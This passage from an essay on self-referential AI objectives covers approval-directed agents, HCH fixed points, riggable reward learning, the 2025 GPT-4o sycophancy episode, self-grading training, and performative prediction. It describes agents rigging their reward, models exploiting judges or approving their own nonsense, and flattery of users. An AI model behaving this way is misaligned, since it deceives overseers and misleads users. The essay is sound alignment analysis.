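Wright avoids the problem by putting the conditions first: if suitable conditions hold, then an answer is good if and only if the judge approves of it. This implies nothing about things in the dark, so it no longer implies anything false about the chameleon there. For the company, this is a serious drawback, because nobody will ever review most of the system's answers and the definition doesn't cover those. A better solution is to ask the pharmacist to assess the answer as the user will receive it, without the check. Peter Railton did something similar in 1986, when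 he defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of her would want her to want in her actual situation.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea of hypothetical approval into a design for AI systems. An approval-directed agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate highest. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he states the rule as follows. The agent picks the action a that maximizes

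V(a) = how good an action the human operator would consider a to be, upon reflection.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes how this might work if the agent could estimate the answer to any question posed in ordinary language. For each possible action, the agent would estimate how the operator would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It would then take the action with the highest expected rating. The operator doesn't actually rate most of the actions, so he can oversee many agents at once, and the rule can assume more thought per decision than anyone could give in practice.

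Whether an agent acts cautiously can depend on how the operator rates its actions. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the operator knows whether it will. If the operator gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to every other, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking a detour, so the agent drives across. If the operator instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for a detour in either case, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour. An answering system that was 99% sure about the two medicines would need ratings of this second kind to recommend asking a pharmacist.

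Whether this definition is circular depends on how the company explains "upon reflection". Explaining it as "until the operator reaches the right answer" repeats the trivial version of suitable conditions. "If the operator made no mistakes" and "according to what he really wants" are also circular, because one would already need to know the objective to identify his mistakes or his real wishes. Christiano calls defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem. He prefers to base it on an explicit process that starts from how people actually behave, and suggests as an example what the operator would say after a few hours at his desk in completely normal conditions. These conditions are a fixed list, so the definition is not circular, but it may be wrong.

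More hours of reflection would not necessarily help. Christiano points out that very long reflection might change the operator's priorities, for instance by making him care less about the real world or convincing him that he is living in a simulation. Anyone who counts these changes as errors and others as progress is again relying on a standard outside the definition.

This definition could also lead to a regress, because an agent that had to ask what the operator would approve of before every step could never take the steps needed to answer. Christiano replies that a computer moves a number from one place to another because that is the next instruction in its program. A programmer may have chosen the instruction because the operator would approve of it, but the computer doesn't have to work this out, so the regress ends in ordinary code.

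Approval-directed agents have an obvious limitation, which Christiano accepts. A chess program directed by approval makes moves that its operator thinks are good, whereas one directed by the rules of chess makes moves that win. Defining good outputs by approval therefore wastes ability wherever a clear independent standard exists. (The operator could do better with help from the system he is judging, which raises difficulties of its own.)

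### Judging actions and judging futures

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is of the same general type but more ambitious. He suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers both this proposal and Christiano's, because both give a way to find out what is good instead of defining it directly.

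Yudkowsky's proposal concerns the wishes of all humanity and Christiano's the approval of one operator, and the two require very different amounts of reflection. Christiano argues that people judging a whole future would have to evaluate billions of years and worlds as strange to them as ours would be to the first farmers. They might have to become radically wiser first. An operator can judge an action well enough to guide an AI system by knowing only what the system knows. Christiano gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With unlimited reflection, the operator would find out which one. But if the system can't find out, the operator only needs to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the system's evidence. A real operator could do that much reflection, and engineers could use his verdicts as training examples. Arbital's *Act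 based agents* calls such systems "act-based" because they focus on their users' short-term instrumental preferences.

Yudkowsky's proposal also refers to itself in a way that Christiano's formula doesn't. He wanted the extrapolation to proceed as people wish it to. If this means their present wishes, the definition has a starting point, because people decide now which changes to themselves would be improvements. If it means the wishes they would have after the extrapolation, the resulting people have to approve of the process that changed them, and more than one process may meet that condition. People made ruthless by one process and people made gentle by another might each endorse the process that changed them. Requiring people to agree wouldn't settle which process to use, since everyone could agree after either.

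Christiano's "few hours" avoids most of this because it changes the operator very little, but it gives his present prejudices a large influence. Christiano hopes to reduce that influence gradually through a recursion that starts with simple agents and simple overseers as its base case and lets the overseers approve of better ones. Whether this leads to a good result depends on whether each overseer can recognize an improvement, and Christiano gives reasons for hope but no proof.

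### Asking the present judge

An agent that seeks approval could get it by deceiving the judge. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes discusses a way to prevent this, described by Abram Demski in 2018, in which the agent evaluates its plans by what a person would approve of now. An agent that tries to maximize her later approval has a reason to manipulate her. Judged by her current approval, the plan "brainwash her into approving" should get a low score, because she doesn't want to be brainwashed.

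The answering system's answer is good if the user, as she was before the conversation, would approve of it given accurate information and a few hours to think. The answer can't change who she was before the conversation, so it can't influence the standard used to judge it.

Demski saw two problems with this. A real person can't inspect millions of plans, so the agent has to consult a learned imitation of her judgment, which may differ from the real thing. The imitation is also limited to what she knows. If a plan depends on physics she has never heard of, neither she nor a faithful copy can tell whether it is good. Christiano meant his work on training people and machines together to solve both problems, but Byrnes doubts it would succeed.

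Byrnes adds a comparison with human pride. A man called Alex admires someone who values honesty, and has come to take pride in his own honesty. He would love this person's praise, but he doesn't try to win it with a clever lie, because imagining what the person would think of the lie puts him off. Byrnes concludes that a mind can care a great deal about someone's approval and still judge its plans by what that person would think of them now. The example shows that this is possible, at least sometimes and in people, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI system that works this way.

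One commenter objected that if the approval Alex imagines drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes answered that he was studying pride to learn how motivation works and was not proposing to copy it into machines. The objection still applies to the definition with a date. The company has to check an imitation of the user's judgment against something, and if it uses her later ratings, the answers can influence the standard again.

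### Rigging the standard

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of this kind of influence for an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. In the paper's example, a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent, and the answer settles which career counts as success. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

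If both parents would give the same answer, it makes no difference which one the child asks, and the child just discovers a fact. But suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The child now chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, and it asks its mother because banking pays better.

In general, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability after every complete history h, where a history is a list of the agent's actions and what it observed. The process is uninfluenceable if each possible world w by itself fixes a probability for each reward function, so that

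P(R after h) = the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P(R in w) × P(w given h).

The agent's actions can then affect only what it learns about which world it is in. A learning process is riggable if the average reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on how it acts. The child with disagreeing parents can expect the banker's reward function if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father, so its learning process is riggable.

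Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the child has no idea what either parent will say, and the two answers are independent. Each career is equally likely whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the average in either direction. But if the parents disagree, its career depends on which one it asked, and no fact about the world made that career the right one. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a chess player that is assigned a colour by a coin toss and rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its own colour loses. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the player makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

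A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every standard it might have. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. It already knows what she will say, so it gives up the point only to make her answer count. In a simulation on a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent two parents who would both say "doctor", and the agent knew this. It avoided asking either parent and went straight for the banker's money. As long as it hadn't asked, each career counted for half, so it credited itself with 4.9 points, although it earned −0.1 by the doctor's standard, which it knew it would have learned by asking.

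If a good answer is one that the user approves of after reading it, the answering system is in the child's position. Some answers might leave users better informed and harder to please, while others might leave them easier to please. A system that planned ahead and learned its standard from users' later ratings would have an incentive to give the latter.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the reward described in whatever note is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the note would have said had nobody switched the agent on, writing a new note achieves nothing. The company could likewise define good answers as those its judges would have approved of if the system had never been in use. This definition is not circular, and any learning process can be changed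 in this way.

One drawback of this approach is that nothing the judges learned from the system could count, even if it correctly taught them about a drug reaction. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance, including the definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent". The choice between a modifiable process and a fixed one resembles the choice between Pettit's account and the fixed list. If judges may correct the conditions as they go, the system may be able to influence the corrections.

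A person's approval can also change over time, and it is unclear which version of her should decide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences change and compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should do for them. It argues that common methods, including those for training recommender systems, may reward a system for influencing what its users want or for keeping their preferences from changing. It also suggests there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour when preferences change. A user may have been uninformed earlier or manipulated later, and deciding which happened requires a standard other than her approval.

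### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

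OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's earlier explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. These were early assessments, and the update included several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

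The tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward signal. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' reactions. That decision was right if a good answer is one that users approve of when they read it, but OpenAI later said it was wrong.

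A supporter of response-dependence could say that OpenAI chose the wrong conditions. The same users might have disapproved of the flattery a week later, after acting on it. Pettit's account fits this well, since people learn to discount what they thought while someone was flattering them. This reply would still leave open whose approval counts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that no single default can suit all of them.

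The episode is weaker evidence about rigging, because OpenAI doesn't report that the model changed what its users wanted. If they already liked agreeable answers, that would explain the ratings. The company also didn't need a theory of ideal conditions to recognize the mistake. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could judge the users' approval by a written rule that didn't depend on that approval.

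## Objectives that refer to the system's own answers

A rater who knows no pharmacology could judge the answer about the two medicines better with help, and the answering system itself may be the most knowledgeable helper available. Before giving a mark, she could ask it how the body breaks down each drug. Christiano proposed such an arrangement for his approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if someone asked him to rate the action instead of letting Arthur take it, and Hugh may consult Arthur first.

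The purpose is to get a smarter overseer. If Hugh thinks for a long time, he can judge an agent slightly smarter than he is. With that agent's help, he can judge one slightly smarter still, and so on, up to the limit of the available technology.

However, the arrangement refers to itself when used as a definition of good answers. A good answer is one that Hugh would rate highly with Arthur's help. That help consists of more answers, which Arthur also chooses by how Hugh would rate them with Arthur's help. The definition therefore contains an infinite regress even before Arthur does anything.

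In practice, engineers ask Hugh to rate a random sample of Arthur's proposals and train a model of his judgment on the ratings. An untrained Arthur can't usefully help, so Hugh makes the first ratings alone and later ones with help from a better Arthur. But the definition doesn't include this starting point, and without it, more than one standard of good answers may satisfy the definition.

### Humans consulting HCH

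Christiano reduced the idea to its simplest form in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely. It gives "upon reflection" a possible meaning that doesn't require anyone to reflect for a thousand years, since each copy of Hugh can think for only an hour.

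In symbols, let M be a machine, understood as a rule that gives an answer to every question, and let H(M) be the rule that Hugh follows when he has M to consult. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the same thing, "Amp" being short for amplification, and describes training M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation ever becomes perfect, then

M = H(M).

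HCH is therefore a fixed point of H, but the equation doesn't guarantee that it is the only one. A commenter called cousin_it raised this under Christiano's post. The machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Hugh would then repeat it, so the machine would have imitated him perfectly and the equation would hold. Or the machine might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof.

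Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that a chain of them may never end, then HCH has a class of solutions even after Hugh is completely specified. He added that ruling out a bad solution takes work, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one automatically.

A more suspicious Hugh might refuse to read strange messages. But Christiano notes that the more guarded Hugh is, the less capable the whole system will be, because he also turns away useful help.

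### One question and three people

The problem doesn't depend on brainwashing. Suppose the only question is whether the two medicines are safe together, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The correct answer is "no", and the machine gives it with probability q. Hugh might be any one of three people.

The first knows the subject and answers "no" without consulting the machine. A perfect imitation of him also answers "no", so q = 1 is the only solution.

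The second asks the machine the same question and repeats its reply. The equation becomes q = q, which every value satisfies, so it contains no information about medicines. A machine that always says "yes" imitates him perfectly, as does one that always says "no" or one that says "no" a third of the time.

The third person asks the machine and then gives the opposite answer, so a machine that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" doesn't imitate him. If the machine answers "yes" with probability q, he answers "yes" with probability 1 − q. Imitating him requires q = 1 − q, so the machine has to choose its answer at random with q = 1/2.

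A small amount of independent knowledge changes the second case completely. Suppose that he looks in a reliable reference book one time in a hundred and repeats the machine's reply the other 99 times. Then

q = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q,

and the only solution is q = 1. The machine always gives the correct answer, although almost every consultation just passes on another one. If the book contains a misprint, the only solution is that the machine always gives the wrong answer.

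### Numbered levels

The most direct remedy is to number the machines. M0 answers as Hugh would unaided, M1 as he would with M0, and in general

M(n + 1) = H(M(n)).

This is a well-founded recursion, so every machine in the series has a definite answer. The person who repeats the machine must answer for himself at level 0, and every later machine gives that same answer. The person who contradicts the machine produces "no", "yes", "no", "yes" and so on. His answers never settle, so the company would have to explain why it stopped at level 6 instead of level 7. They would settle if each new machine instead imitated him consulting a randomly chosen earlier one. M0 would answer "no", M1 would answer "yes", and every later machine would give each answer half the time.

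*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the series into a training method called iterated amplification. A person divides a question into smaller ones, several copies of a model X answer them, and the person combines the replies. X then learns to give the combined answer in one step. Because X starts out answering at random, it first learns the simple answers the person can give alone. Once X can supply these, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers next. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.

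Tests of the method used five kinds of puzzle. In one, a list assigns to each of 64 numbers another of the 64, and the model has to find which number it reaches after following the list for up to 64 steps. A 64-step question can be divided into two 32-step questions, with the second starting where the first ends. The model learned all five kinds of puzzle, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide questions and combine answers, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

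A program divided up the puzzles in these experiments, and the researchers could compute the correct answer to each one. Christiano and colleagues say that the results therefore do not show whether people can divide up interesting real questions. They also explain that no outside measure of a good answer guides the training, and that the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". That was enough for the puzzles because the method of division was correct. If a pharmacist always forgot to ask about the patient's kidneys, each level would learn answers that ignored them.

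### Depth budgets and smaller questions

A depth budget has the same effect as numbered levels but requires only one machine. Each question comes with a numerical budget, and Hugh may ask the machine only questions with lower budgets. When the budget is 0, he must answer unaided. The person who contradicts the machine then says "no" if the budget is even and "yes" if it is odd.

The budget also limits how much the copies can achieve together. In the discussion of HCH, cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That makes 1,111,111,111 people, who would work for about three million years in total. Christiano guessed that they might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he called this hard to know and said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it wondered how they could get that far, since each person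 has only a day, which isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggested that Hugh should ask only questions smaller than the one he was given, under some ordering in which every chain of ever-smaller questions ends. This rules out the person who repeats the machine's answer and the one who contradicts it, because both ask the machine the same question they were given. A pharmacist could still ask whether the first drug slows the breakdown of the second, and whether more of the second would do harm.

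The meaning of "smaller" is unclear. If it means shorter, anyone can check whether one question is smaller than another, and every chain of questions ends, but Hugh can't ask a long question that would help him with a short one. If it means easier, Hugh has to know which questions are easier before he has the answers. Another commenter, Vaniver, proposed that Hugh could pass on a record of all the questions so far, so that someone would notice if question A depended on B, B on C and C on A. This would catch exact repetitions but not an endless series of new questions.

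Kennaway also doubted that the machine adds anything, since Hugh could work through the smaller questions himself and reach the same answer more slowly. That seems right if Hugh has unlimited time, but a person with one hour can't work through a thousand questions.

### Random stopping

Chance can end the consultations instead of a budget. Each copy of Hugh draws a lot before he starts, and with probability p he must answer unaided. Otherwise he asks k questions, each to a new copy who draws his own lot. Each copy therefore consults k(1 − p) new copies on average.

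Let s be the probability that the whole tree of consultations ends. It ends if the first copy must answer unaided, or if he asks his k questions and all k of the smaller trees end. So

s = p + (1 − p) × sᵏ.

One solution is always s = 1, but if there is a smaller one, that is the true probability. The probability that the tree ends within zero levels is 0. Putting 0 into the right-hand side gives p, the probability that it ends within one level. Putting p in gives the probability for two levels, and so on. These probabilities rise towards the smallest solution and can't pass it.

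If we draw the right-hand side as a curve, it starts at height p when s = 0 and reaches 1 when s = 1, getting steeper on the way (for k = 1 it is a straight line). It meets the diagonal at a value below 1 only if it is steeper than the diagonal at s = 1, where its slope is k(1 − p). The tree is therefore certain to end only if

k(1 − p) ≤ 1.

For ten questions per person, p must therefore be at least 0.9. With p = 0.8, there is about a 17% chance that the consultations never finish.

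This severely limits how much help the copies can get. At p = 0.9, nine in ten copies have to answer without help. At p = 0.95, the average tree contains only two people, compared with more than a billion under the ten-level budget.

A lower p can bring back the problem of several solutions. Suppose Hugh asks three copies and goes with the majority, unaided copies are equally likely to say "yes" and "no", and p is 0.1. Then k(1 − p) is 2.7, and the equation for the machine's answer has three solutions, in which the machine says "no" about 6%, 50% or 94% of the time. The two extreme solutions result purely from conformity, since the few copies who answer for themselves are evenly divided.

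The table compares the remedies for the three people, on the assumption that each would say "no" if he had to answer unaided.

| Person | Solutions of M = H(M) | Levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Only smaller questions | Random stopping, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | "no" | no, no, no, no | "no" | "no" |
| Repeats the machine | any answer | no, no, no, no | not allowed | "no" |
| Contradicts the machine | coin toss | no, yes, no, yes | not allowed | "no" about 53% of the time |

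In the second row, levels and random stopping both give the answer the person would have given alone. Both methods use his unaided judgment to select among the solutions, so if that judgment is wrong, the result is wrong too.

### Reflective oracles

Some researchers have kept the loop and looked for a solution that uses chance, as the coin toss does. In *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), programs can toss coins and consult an imaginary device called an oracle. A program may ask the oracle whether a given program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must follow these rules:

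- if the probability is above p, it always answers "yes";
- if the probability is below p, it always answers "no";
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always say "yes" and the program would always output 0, a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction. At exactly one half, the oracle may toss a coin to choose its answer, and the program then outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all such programs at once, provided the programs are practically certain to finish and output 0 or 1.

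Their theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution. A program that sends the oracle the same query about itself and does what the oracle predicts can always output 1, always output 0, or output each half the time. Games can also have several solutions. If players use a reflective oracle to choose their best moves, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Every equilibrium of a game has some reflective oracle that leads the players to it. For example, if two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right.

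*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that a computer could approximate some reflective oracles, making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but could not do this for others. It also says that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

Abram Demski has warned against accepting a solution just because it is consistent. The universal answer is perfectly consistent. He thinks we want consistency that results from sufficiently humanlike deliberation, and he mentions recursion budgets and random stopping as ways to avoid strange fixed points of HCH. This seems right for the intended objective. A coin toss removes the contradiction from the question about the medicines, but it isn't what a user asking that question wants.

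### Models that grade their own answers

Researchers now routinely train language models on grades that the same models have given, so the circularity is an engineering problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did this with a small model from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution. The same model, with its current weights, then read the solution together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward rose with the probability the model gave to the reply "Yes" and never depended on the true answers.

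The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as that of a model Rentschler and Roberts rewarded for matching the true answers. Their explanation is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If so, the untrained model already recognized many correct solutions that it seldom produced, and training drew on that knowledge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that, on medical and scientific questions, a small model that judged itself did nearly as well as one trained by much larger judges.

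But a model can earn the highest reward without knowing any mathematics, by writing nonsense and approving all of it. When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the model's grades with those of three other models didn't prevent the collapse.

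When the grading question included the true answer in 10% of cases, accuracy stayed stable. Including it in 1% of cases still prevented the collapse, though accuracy was slightly lower. This loosely resembles the person who checks the reference book one time in a hundred, but training makes small corrections and doesn't solve an equation. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of problem. Still, it is good evidence that the grades alone didn't determine what the model would come to treat as correct.

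Even the format of the grades can affect how much training improves accuracy. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge whether answers met written criteria. A copy of the model, updated after every training step, checked the model's reasoning and supplied the reward. When both the model and the copy answered "yes" or "no", the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy rose only from 0.729 to 0.730. Training had made "yes" more probable in general, including when the model was checking itself. When the copy instead gave a score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 0.724 to 0.787.

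This change closed one shortcut but didn't make the training safe to continue indefinitely. By the end of the main experiment, the model's score on a set of hard criteria had risen to 75.9%, from 73.7% at an earlier point, but its accuracy on the full set had dropped from 95.3% to 89.7%. Liu and colleagues therefore used 100 examples that people had checked to decide when to stop. These examples never affected the reward, but they were used to choose which version of the model to keep, so the standard still came partly from outside the loop. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a stranger failure, in which models that graded their own stories learned to insert non-English fragments into them.

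Other methods reward a model for giving its own most common answer. Suppose the answering system answers the question about the medicines ten times, and six of the answers are "yes". Each "yes" earns 1 and each "no" earns 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the probability of the model's most probable answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. The system would go from giving the wrong answer, "yes", six times in ten to giving it almost every time.

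*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) seems more hopeful, since it finds that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks as the model repeatedly rewards itself. However, the early rounds in this theory reward the answers in which the model is most confident, whether or not they fit anyone's true preferences. The theory explains how a hesitant model can learn to reliably give the answer it was already most confident in, which is useful only if that answer is good.

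### Older judges and written principles

A company can avoid circularity by having an earlier copy of the model grade the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reports a comparison in which a frozen copy of a base model was given a question, the available evidence and one proposed answer from its successor. The successor received a reward of 1 if the copy judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The copy's weights dated from before the training, so nothing the successor did could change the standard, and defining good answers by the copy's verdicts is therefore not circular.

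A frozen copy keeps its mistakes. If it wrongly rates the two medicines as safe together, its successor earns 0 for answering otherwise, even if the successor has since learned the correct answer. A frozen judge can also become too weak. *J-Zero* (2026) describes how progress under such a judge stalled once the trained model reached the judge's level, because the judge's rewards no longer separated good answers from bad ones. A model also has time to find weaknesses in a judge that stays fixed. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports that a model learned to exploit a fixed judge, and that retraining the judge reduced the problem.

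The evidence on how much freezing the checker limits performance is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the hard criteria started at 60.8% and reached at most 62.7% with a frozen checker, compared with 73.7% at the chosen stopping point with an updated one. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between frozen and updated checkers, possibly because their school problems were easy for the untrained model to check.

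If each version of a system instead grades the next, the standard can improve from version to version while every chain of grading still ends at the first version. But mistakes can also pass down the chain, and some may be hard to see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained another model on these numbers, it sometimes acquired the obsession, although the numbers contained no references to cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can pass on in this way too.

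*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is correct, the danger may be much smaller with other methods. The effect also concerns models that imitate another model's outputs, as in iterated amplification, and is less clearly a risk when the earlier model supplies only a grade.

A written text is another fixed standard, because it doesn't change when the model's answers do. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how the company uses a document of principles at several stages of training its Claude models. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, which Anthropic can then use to train future versions. If the document requires honesty about uncertainty, a confident guess about the medicines violates it, no matter how many copies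 of the model approve of the guess.

But the model itself often has to interpret the text. Two versions of the model could use the same text and rank the same answers differently, because one takes "honest" to rule out comforting half-truths and the other doesn't. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the checker also used written standards that stayed the same throughout, and training still made it say "yes" too often. A text fixes the objective only to the extent that something keeps its interpretation stable, such as an earlier version of the model or people who check a sample of the rankings. The text may also contain mistakes, which every version that follows it faithfully will repeat.

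### Goals that depend on the agent

A system's objective can also refer to the system by depending on what it has already learned. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how people keep inventing new goals, such as visiting 46,495 pubs, which put one man in the *Guinness Book of World Records*. In his model, an agent chooses a goal and then earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal state. The agent chooses the goal using a subjective function, a standard that depends on features of the agent.

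His main example is expected prediction error, which measures how much better the agent will do than it expects. Let V be the total reward that the agent would really earn in pursuit of a goal, with later rewards counting for less, and let V̂ be the agent's estimate of V. After each step t, the prediction error is

δ(t) = R(t) + γ × V̂(t + 1) − V̂(t),

where R(t) is the reward and γ is the discount, as in the formula for DQN. Adding the first two errors, with the second discounted, gives

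δ(0) + γ × δ(1) = R(0) + γ × R(1) + γ² × V̂(2) − V̂(0).

The estimate V̂(1) has cancelled out. As we add more steps, the intermediate estimates all cancel and the last one shrinks to nothing. What remains is the total reward minus the first estimate, so the expected prediction error is

U = V − V̂.

Suppose that the answering system could choose what to practise. It expects to earn 0.5 on questions about medicines but would really earn 0.8, so U is 0.3 and the system favours that goal. Once its estimate has risen to 0.8, U is 0 and it moves on. U is also 0 for a goal that the system knows it can't reach. The system therefore prefers goals that are neither too easy nor too hard.

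The agent uses prediction errors to correct its estimate V̂, so the definition would be circular if V̂ changed while serving as the standard. Gershman therefore assumes that V̂ is frozen, or changes only slowly, while the agent computes its errors. Using an earlier copy of a system to grade its successor avoids circularity in the same way. An engineer could work out V and V̂ for each possible goal without knowing which goal the agent will choose.

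One of Gershman's criteria for a good subjective function is that the agent can't easily satisfy it by deceiving itself. An agent that chose its own rewards might decide that everything is wonderful. Under expected prediction error it would gain nothing, because it would also expect everything to be wonderful, and U would be 0. It could instead stay pessimistic, so that success kept surprising it. Gershman's answer is a mixed standard,

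αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that refused to learn would lose some of the real reward V. How well this works depends on α, and with α close to 0 there may still be something to gain from low expectations. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and so in how easily they deceive themselves. He hasn't yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm or tested how well it works with a very large number of possible goals.

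Gershman also points out that one can rewrite any problem of this kind as an ordinary one by counting the agent's internal state as part of its environment. The designer still chooses the rule that turns that state into a goal, and in his framework every such rule is equally good in the technical sense. A company could adopt expected prediction error as the objective without circularity, but it would have to want a system that looks for things to learn. Once the answering system could predict how well it does on questions about medicines, expected prediction error alone would give it no reason to choose those questions again, however many users were still asking them.

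## Objectives whose target changes when the output is read

Users also ask the answering system about the future. For these questions, the company can define a good answer as a forecast that matches what happens. This definition isn't circular, because it doesn't refer to anyone's approval or to the system's other answers, and a clerk could apply it by collecting a hundred forecasts that each gave an event a 70% chance and counting how many of the events occurred. But people may act on a forecast, and then what happens depends on the system's output.

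A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the term comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one. A performative prediction does describe an outcome, so it can make itself true or false.

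### A play, a bank and an outbreak

Let p be the probability that the system announces for an event, and f(p) the probability of the event once people have read p. The answer p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. Three examples show how many such answers there can be.

- **A play.** A user asks whether a new play will sell out. A hopeful forecast sells tickets, and f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Setting this equal to p gives one self-consistent answer, 0.5.
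- **A bank.** A user asks whether a bank will suffer a run this week. Customers withdraw their money if the forecast is 0.5 or more, so f(p) is 0.05 below 0.5 and 0.95 from there on. Both 0.05 and 0.95 are self-consistent.
- **An outbreak.** A user asks whether an outbreak will overwhelm the town's hospital. The town takes precautions if the forecast is 0.5 or more, so f(p) is 0.9 below 0.5 and 0.1 from there on. No answer is self-consistent.

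HCH could also have one solution, several or none, but its designers could add a depth budget. Here f describes how an audience reacts, which rewording the definition won't change.

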